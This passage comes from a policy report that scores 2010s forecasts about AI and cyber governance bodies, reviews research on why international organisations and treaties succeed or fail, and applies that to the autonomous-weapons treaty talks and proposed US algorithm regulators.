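The 12 that formed took nine months on average, but hardly any took about that long. Nine formed in the year they were proposed, mostly because the proposer could adopt the text alone or published it only after the parties had agreed. The UK Act and the Pall Mall code took a year. The science panel took seven years, and the Shanghai organisation, the nearest match to the regulator, took eight to reach a signed agreement that is not yet in force. Standing bodies that many governments have to join are slow to form. Even Eisenhower's atomic agency, which both superpowers favoured, took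 three and a half years.

These 23 cases can't supply a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample, the usual 95% margin would put the true share that forms anywhere between 33% and 71%. They are far from random, since OpenAI accounts for three of them, Macron launched two, and people remember proposals that had famous sponsors. A counterexample in the table can still refute a claim that something is always necessary.

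### Four kinds of forecast

| Forecast | Who made it | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A process was dead | Council on Foreign Relations, D'Incau and Soesanto, Henriksen | All three failed within four years |
| No general binding regime would come soon | Nye, D'Incau and Soesanto, Henriksen, Schmitt, Erdélyi and Goldsmith | All five have held so far |
| A technical scheme would fail | Abelson and colleagues, Bellovin and colleagues | Held on the design; the harm they feared is untested |
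| A firm would keep its word | The firms themselves | Several pledges lasted about six years |

D'Incau and Soesanto appear in both of the first two rows, as does Henriksen. All three correctly predicted that governments would not agree on new law, but wrongly concluded that they would therefore stop meeting. Talking takes little effort for a foreign ministry, and a government that walks out leaves the agenda to its rivals. Grigsby did better in 2017 because he asked what Washington would do once it saw the alternatives.

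The same mistake is tempting with AI. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argued in 2025 that clashing national interests and the speed of the technology made meaningful agreements in advance "nearly impossible". The title also declares a death, but Leicht still expected narrow deals in reaction to crises, and the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 looks like one. He also thought a Chinese-led effort without equally strong American backing was very likely to fail. The Shanghai organisation has 38 members, but none is known to have accepted a limit on its AI, so whether it has failed depends on what he meant by failure.

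The cryptographers based their forecasts on how a scheme would fail. Abelson and colleagues could identify the step where it would break, and Tromer broke CLEAR at that step. Their opponents predicted that someone would find a solution, but they could not describe one that survived review.

Hardly anyone outside the companies forecast in the 2010s that a firm would keep a particular promise, so the evidence here is how long the pledges themselves lasted. Google's list of things it would not build lasted six years and eight months. OpenAI's profit caps and its refusal to license AGI to Microsoft both date from 2019 and ended in October 2025. For each pledge, a forecast on the first day that it would last at least five years would have been right, but a forecast of ten years would have been wrong. All three ended after the technology had become far more valuable and keeping the promises meant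 giving something up.

### Always predicting "no new body with binding powers"

A simple baseline for judging the experts is to predict every time that no new global body able to bind governments or companies will result. That prediction would have been right in all nine of the table's international cases, from the science panel to the Pall Mall code. A forecaster who gave such a body a 0% chance each time would have a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who gave it a 10% chance would have a score of 0.01.

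Much of the rule's success came from easy questions. Only three of the nine proposals sought binding international rules: the regulator in its later stages, Russia's treaty and the Digital Geneva Convention. These have been pending for a combined 44 years, 27 of them for Russia's treaty. If each had a 5% chance of succeeding each year, there would be about a 10% chance that none had succeeded by now. With a 2% yearly chance, it would be 41%. The record is therefore consistent with such rules being impossible, but also with their being unlikely in any given year. A 2% yearly chance amounts to about 18% over a decade.

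Small changes of wording would also have lowered the rule's score. "No new international body" would have been wrong because of the UN Panel. "No new binding treaty" would have been wrong because of the UN convention on cybercrime and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024. Without the word "global", the rule would have a possible counterexample in the EU's AI Office, which enforces rules for general-purpose models in 27 countries, though it is a department of the European Commission.

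Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, tested a rule of this kind over a much longer period. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. They compared the forecasters with a rule that always predicted no change, and with one that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

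| Brier scores over 25 years | Always "no change" | Always the true frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Changed borders | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasters did better than a prediction of "no change" on both subjects, but specialists beat other educated people only on nuclear weapons. When nuclear specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have needed to ask only a few questions, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its existence was threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions deter it.

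The study's samples were small, its forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, which they admit skewed the results. Still, it shows why the benchmark for the 2010s is so hard to beat. Five of 42 nuclear questions and nine of 40 border questions ended in change, so a knowledgeable person had something to spot. The proposals of the 2010s produced no binding global bodies, so nobody could have earned credit for foreseeing one.

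### What usually happens to organisations and treaties

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had died by 2015, at an average age of 23. It counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. Governments replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other bodies, while 48 went ten years without activity.

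Forty-seven of the 561 organisations ended within their first decade, which gives a new organisation about a 92% chance of reaching its tenth birthday. That is a sensible starting estimate for the Shanghai organisation once its agreement takes effect. Its training and technical work also improves its chances, since technical organisations were less likely to end than economic ones. In the First World War and the decade after it, two of 19 technical organisations ended, as did both security organisations. Each additional member went with a roughly 3% lower risk of ending, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cautions that success may also attract members.

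These figures don't cover the UN Panel because the study leaves out bodies that other organisations create. It cites earlier research in which such bodies ceased to exist at a significantly higher rate. The study also leaves out proposals that never became organisations, so it doesn't show how often a proposal such as a regulator gets as far as a founding treaty.

Survival is also a low standard for judging an organisation. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, examined whether 70 economic organisations were still active between 1948 and 2013, and whether their members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and shared language would predict. About 52% met both tests and 10% were dead. Gray calls the other 38% zombies, because they kept up some activity while their members traded less than predicted. The 38% is rough, since trade can be low for many reasons besides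 a weak organisation. She attributes the difference to the secretariats of living organisations, which can attract good staff and act without asking member governments each time.

The Global Partnership on AI struggled with staff turnover and with governments that kept control of policy. In a later brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with their past levels. By that measure, the Paris Call, which ran six working groups in 2021, looks closer to stagnant than dead.

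Treaties have a weaker record than organisations. Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of global health law, led a review published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. The team converted the results to a common scale and pooled them by subject. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties reliably did what governments intended. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea showed no measurable effect overall.

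Outside trade and finance, a review of 224 treaty studies found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in large forums tended to have smaller effects, and effects were larger at signing than at later legal stages. The sample is small given that there are more than 250,000 treaties, and governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Still, the findings on oversight are a bad sign for promises backed only by reports or audits.

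### Five explanations

**An existing forum to build on.** The UN could adopt the eleven norms and the science panel without first founding a new organisation, and a parliament can likewise pass a law. Seven proposals, including these, Russia's treaty and the American measures, already had a forum. Four of the seven formed, compared with eight of the other 16, so having a forum hardly affected the odds. Russia has had one for its treaty since 1998. A forum seems to matter more after a failure, because it lets governments try again, as they did in cyberspace after 2017. The literature review *International AI Institutions* warned in 2023 that states increasingly extend existing norms and bodies instead of creating new ones. The Partnership's move into the OECD fits that pattern, unlike the Shanghai organisation.

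**Light powers.** Eleven proposals would not have required anyone to give up control or accept an enforceable duty, if the regulator is counted by its modest first stage. Eight of them formed, compared with four of the 12 that would have required more. If powers made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, but it is weaker because the cases were sorted after the results were known. The AI laboratory and the American commission are exceptions, since neither formed even though neither would have bound anyone. The laboratory needed a lot of money, and the commission needed a Congress willing to legislate.

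Proposals for light powers also achieved little. Of the proposals that were put into practice, three of the eight light ones had some effect on conduct, as did two of the four demanding ones.

**A great power can set up a new body without its rivals when willing countries are enough.** China got the agreement for an organisation signed within a year of proposing it, and in 2018 Russia got an open-ended UN group over American objections. Russia's proposed treaty and the Baruch Plan needed a rival's signature, and both failed. When a sponsor did succeed without its rivals, the drawback was in who joined.

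It is less clear whether a powerful state's absence also dooms a body. The conference paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly* found that organisations tended to survive when a dominant regional state left, and that many such states later returned, often after reforms. Organisations were more likely to die when a larger share of members left. These findings are mildly encouraging for the UN Panel, although states that leave a body, unlike those that never join, once thought it worth joining.

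**Promises may have worked better when someone other than the promiser enforced them.** Only the 12 cases that formed can test this explanation, because it concerns conduct. Five had an outside enforcer, and three of those changed conduct: the agreement between Obama and Xi, backed by the threat of American sanctions; the UK Act; and OpenAI's nonprofit control, which two attorneys general now supervise. Of the seven without an outside enforcer, two had some effect. These were the companies' joint promises and Google's limits, which Google's own staff did much to enforce.

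Two of the measures that failed were enforceable. Australia can fine companies, but its police have never used the power to demand a new capability. Microsoft could have held OpenAI to their contract, but both companies wanted to change the clause, and the public it was supposed to protect was not a party. Whoever can enforce a rule also needs a reason to do so. With that condition added, this explanation is the best supported of the five, because the treaty review reached a similar result from entirely different cases.

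Leicht's main argument is that governments make agreements after a crisis and seldom before one. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came when Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships. AI partly fits this pattern. The science panel had shrunk to a partnership with little influence before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within two years there were White House commitments, a summit at Bletchley Park and a UN promise of a new panel. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 had a quicker effect. In September alone, the UN Scientific Panel on AI issued an unedited advance version of its brief, the United States and China agreed on their channel, and six companies signed the accord.

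Other shocks did not have this effect. WannaCry struck six weeks before the UN cyber talks collapsed, and NotPetya four days after. Congress did not pass an encryption law after the San Bernardino shooting. The Salt Typhoon intrusions pushed American officials towards recommending encryption. Alarming events are so common that it is easy to find one before any success and call it the cause.

Shocks explain the timing of agreements better than their content. Leicht advises people to have modest proposals ready for a crisis, but Clark and Hadfield's plan had been available for seven years when the companies signed their accord in 2026, and the text they adopted was reportedly one signatory's last-minute draft. Shocks can also destroy institutions. *What Kills International Organizations*, a follow-up to the survival study, identifies outside shocks as a leading reason such organizations end.

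### How vague wording escapes a score

Tetlock and colleagues use the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Many forecasts from the 2010s fail this test.

Some forecasts are hard to judge because they have no end date, like Nye's "any time soon" and Henriksen's "anytime soon", which have both held for years. Others, like Comey's "going dark", have no measure of whether they came true. A third group depends on secret information, such as whether a messaging company has quietly let police into a chat. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* treats this third group as a separate problem, because even exact wording doesn't help when nobody can get the information.

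The same review gives an example of proper forecasting from 1980, which predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. Because the forecast gave a number and a date, anyone can see that it was about 250 million too high.

D'Incau and Soesanto's statement of August 2017, that the UN process "appears dead in the water", could have been just as clear:

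> There is an 80% chance that no group set up by the UN General Assembly to discuss state conduct in cyberspace, whatever its name or size, will adopt a consensus report by 31 December 2021.

The 80% is a guess at what "appears dead" meant, since the authors gave no number. The date allows four years, which is how long the UN took to recover from the first group's failure. The words "whatever its name or size" make clear in advance that an open-ended group counts. Without them, the authors could have said that the old expert process had died and something else had replaced it.

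The open-ended group adopted its report in March 2021, so the rewritten forecast scores 0.64. Three of the five earlier expert groups had produced a report. A forecaster who knew only that record and assumed the UN would try once more would have put the chance of no report at 40% and scored 0.16.

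## Two more proposals as a check: a treaty on autonomous weapons and a regulator for algorithms

The five explanations rest on the same 23 cases that suggested them, so they need testing on other cases. This section applies them to two proposals from the same years, an international treaty on weapons that choose their own targets and a US federal agency to oversee algorithms. This is a weak test because both outcomes are already known.

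### The campaign and the open letter

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They wanted a treaty that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies had them. Under UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), such weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This excludes drones whose pilots pick the target over a video link. States had set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding lasers before any army was using them widely.

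In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI researchers, with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among the signatories. They asked for something narrower, a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and made several predictions.

| Prediction in the 2015 letter | Record by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" | Supporters of a treaty cite AI-powered weapons in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East | Held |
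| If any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable" | Several powers are developing them, but "arms race" has no agreed measure | Broadly held |
| They would become cheap and ubiquitous, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" | Attack drones are cheap and common; most still have a human pilot | Partly held |
| They would reach the black market, terrorists and warlords in time | AI-powered weapons have reached a civil war in Sudan, which is not the same as a black market | Partly held at most |

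The first verdict rests on *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), with the caveat that armies rarely disclose how much a human still approves before a weapon strikes. Even so, the researchers gave a rough time limit that proved right, which few forecasters of the 2010s managed. They were less successful at preventing what they predicted. Hassabis later helped to explain why Google had dropped its 2018 promise not to build weapons.

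### Talks that any state could stop

Governments discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. After three years of informal meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017. This group is separate from the UN cyber group of the same name and is open to every party to the convention.

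In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review the legality of new weapons. The principles are not binding and do not ban any weapons. In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" by 2026 without deciding whether it would be binding. The same year Guterres called for a treaty by 2026.

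| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and talks must weigh states' defence interests |
| United States | Voluntary norms, with each state controlling its own weapons |
| China | In 2018 it backed a ban on use but not on development, with a definition so narrow that few weapons would meet it |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol, negotiated within a year |
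| A coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany | 25 days of negotiation in 2027, ending in a draft protocol |

The account of the 50 states' plan comes from Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Britain did not back their statement. The number of states supporting the treaty depends on what counts as support. The International Committee of the Red Cross reported that more than 70 states wanted to start negotiations. The campaign Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

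### Arguments for and against a ban

The main legal dispute is whether existing law is enough. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Russia and the United States argue that these duties apply whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty answer that the rules assume a person makes the judgment. A commander who launches a drone to search an area for an hour is responsible for the launch but may not know what it will hit, and it might be hard to prove in court that he intended or foresaw the result. It would help to have clear rules on how long and how widely such a weapon may search, which existing law lacks.

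A second dispute concerns accuracy. American officials have argued that autonomy can make strikes more precise and so spare civilians. That may prove true against tanks and ships, which look much the same everywhere. It is less plausible for people, because a fighter who is surrendering and one who is not may differ only in a gesture. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and restricting the rest. By 2026 many of the treaty's supporters wanted a similar mix of bans and restrictions instead of the complete ban proposed in 2013.

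The best argument against any version of the treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine with different software, so an inspector could not tell them apart in a warehouse, and an army could switch from one to the other in wartime. A treaty would have to work more like the laws of war, which rely on investigation after the event, than like nuclear inspection. Supporters can fairly reply that the ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either and has mostly held. But those lasers were never as useful as drones that keep flying when the enemy jams their radio link.

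### The night of 20 November 2026

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account, though he plainly favours a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The text then weakened in stages:

1. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" stood beside "negotiate" as an alternative, and "instrument" beside "protocol".
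2. On Friday afternoon delegates saw a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone knew what that meant.
3. During the night the majority gave up the protocol for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. the text still had the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

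The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

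Thöni is slightly right, because a mandate to elaborate an instrument goes further than the 2023 mandate to formulate elements of one. But Russia and the United States can still veto the final result, so they gave up nothing by agreeing to the mandate.

### Three designs for an American agency

The American proposals range from an office that gives advice to a regulator that can keep a product off the market.

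The law professor Ryan Calo made the mildest proposal in 2014, in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. He began with Toyota drivers who said that their cars had accelerated by themselves. The road safety agency lacked the skill to examine the software and had to borrow engineers from NASA, who cleared the software in 2011. Nevada had a similar problem that year, when its first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance. Calo wanted a small staff of engineers and lawyers who would advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts, and direct money to research, but make no rules at first. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that bureaucratic precedent was against him. The objection has some force, because Calo described the body as the kernel of one that might later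 regulate "in earnest".

In 2016 Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an agency that could certify AI as safe but could not ban anything. A company seeking a certificate would hand over its source code and test results, and the agency would run tests of its own. The incentive would come from the courts:

- **Certified systems.** An injured person would have to prove that someone had been negligent.
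- **Uncertified systems.** The companies that built, sold or operated the system would be liable even if they had been careful, and a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

Suppose a product does $10 million of harm a year and victims can prove negligence for 40% of that harm. Its makers pay $10 million without a certificate and $4 million with one, so the certificate is worth up to $6 million a year to them. If the product is certified, the victims bear that $6 million. Scherer proposed a public fund, but only for cases where every responsible company was insolvent.

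Scherer also suggested that AI awaiting certification might have to stay off networked computers during testing. The Hugging Face break-in came ten years later.

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) went furthest. Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies may sell them. The agency would sort algorithms by how well people could predict and explain them, and leave most of them alone. It could require disclosure from some developers and, for the most dangerous uses, proof of safety before sale. It could also grant partial approval, for example to a car that drives itself only on highways.

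One of Tutt's sample standards would require proof, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If the chance of a fatal accident is the same on every mile, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without one to pass. A fleet whose accident rate was exactly at the limit would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. No company could drive that far before selling cars, so the agency would have to accept simulations or let a limited fleet onto the roads first. Medicines are easier to test because a trial of a few thousand patients can reveal most common harms.

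The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later warned that an agency of this kind could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies a single regulator to capture. Scherer's concern was that experts on today's AI may struggle to assess future systems.

### What exists instead

The American AI safety institute, which the government set up in 2023, comes closest to Calo's commission. Its staff test models and write guidance, and companies take part voluntarily. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the bodies Calo named when he conceded that existing institutions could hold the expertise. It deals with AI models and has little to do with cars or drones.

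The European Union has gone further than Calo or Scherer proposed. Under its AI Act of 2024, makers of some high-risk products must show that the products meet safety requirements before selling them. This resembles the approval Tutt proposed, though many makers may assess their own products. Developers of general-purpose models don't need approval from the European Commission's AI Office before release, which is the requirement Tutt is known for proposing, but the Commission has most of the other powers he proposed. Developers must notify it when a model passes a threshold of training computation, and it can demand documents, test the model, impose fines, and in serious cases order a company to withdraw the model.

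In the United States, the states have acted first, and the result is the "checkerboard of regulatory efforts" that Tutt predicted if regulation fell to them. California now requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, while New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, gives them 72 hours. Calo feared that policy would stay piecemeal, which it has, and that America would lose its lead in innovation, which has not happened in AI.

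Congress came closer to Tutt's plan in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state laws. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between the parties had stalled. The White House accord came the same day.

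Senator Mark Warner, who had proposed the encryption commission in 2016, tried to pass a separate bill to require safety reviews. A Republican objection blocked it, and Warner promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

Scherer's idea has also come back in a milder form. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government-supervised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers do. The proposal combines Scherer's incentive with licensed private regulators like those Clark and Hadfield proposed. Congress has not adopted it.

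### The four questions

| Question | Treaty on autonomous weapons | Calo's commission | Scherer's and Tutt's agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it form? | Not met | Partly met: the safety institute does some of its work | Not met in the United States |
| Did it get the powers asked for? | Not met | Partly met: it advises on AI models only | Not met; the EU has some of Tutt's |
| Did the necessary members join? | Not met: Russia and the United States refuse | Partly met: leading laboratories cooperate by choice | Not met: Congress has not agreed |
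| Did conduct change? | Not met | Not met, as far as outsiders can tell | Not met |

The simple forecast that no new global body or treaty would bind governments on the subject would have been right about the weapons too.

### How the explanations fare

These cases fit well with the idea that proposals are more likely to be adopted if they grant only light powers. States adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019 but refused a treaty. Of the three American designs for a regulator, only Calo's advisory body has even a partial counterpart in the United States. The EU's AI Act is an exception, because it passed despite being demanding.

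Voting rules may explain the exception. EU governments can pass most laws by a qualified majority, together with the European Parliament, so no single country could block the Act. Any one state can block a decision under the weapons convention, and any one senator can block a bill that its sponsor tries to pass by unanimous consent. The cyber cases look similar, since a majority vote revived the talks that a few experts had blocked in 2017. The number of participants who can block a proposal may matter as much as how much it asks of them. This idea also comes from known outcomes, so it needs testing on other cases.

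Having an existing forum did little for the treaty, as it had done little for most of the 23 proposals. Supporters could raise the treaty at the convention each year, but opponents could take part indefinitely without conceding anything. Supporters can also turn to other forums, such as the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations on autonomous weapons.

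They could also negotiate among themselves, as Canada and others did on landmines after a disappointing result under the same convention in 1996. Their treaty opened for signature the next year and has more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. No great power sponsored the landmine ban, which weakens the idea that a body needs a great power as its sponsor if that power's rivals stay out. The ban also shows a weakness of this route, since five countries on Russia's border withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine.

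These cases add little evidence about outside enforcement, because hardly any of the proposals were put into practice. Scherer's plan would have best met the condition of outside enforcement, since injured people have an obvious reason to sue. But it got no further in Congress than Tutt's, so a design that would probably work well is not necessarily easier to adopt.

Crises explain the outcomes least well. By November 2026 autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield, which made the treaty's supporters more urgent but did not move Russia or the United States. The war probably hardened Russia's position, since it is fighting with drones every day. The Hugging Face break-in helped put safety on the agenda in Washington, but the resulting accord has no penalties.

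Tutt had warned that leaving algorithms unregulated could repeat the history of American drug law, in which Congress acted after disasters. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, most of them children, and within a year Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review before sale. The break-in is not known to have killed anyone, so it was a much smaller shock than the disasters Tutt had in mind.
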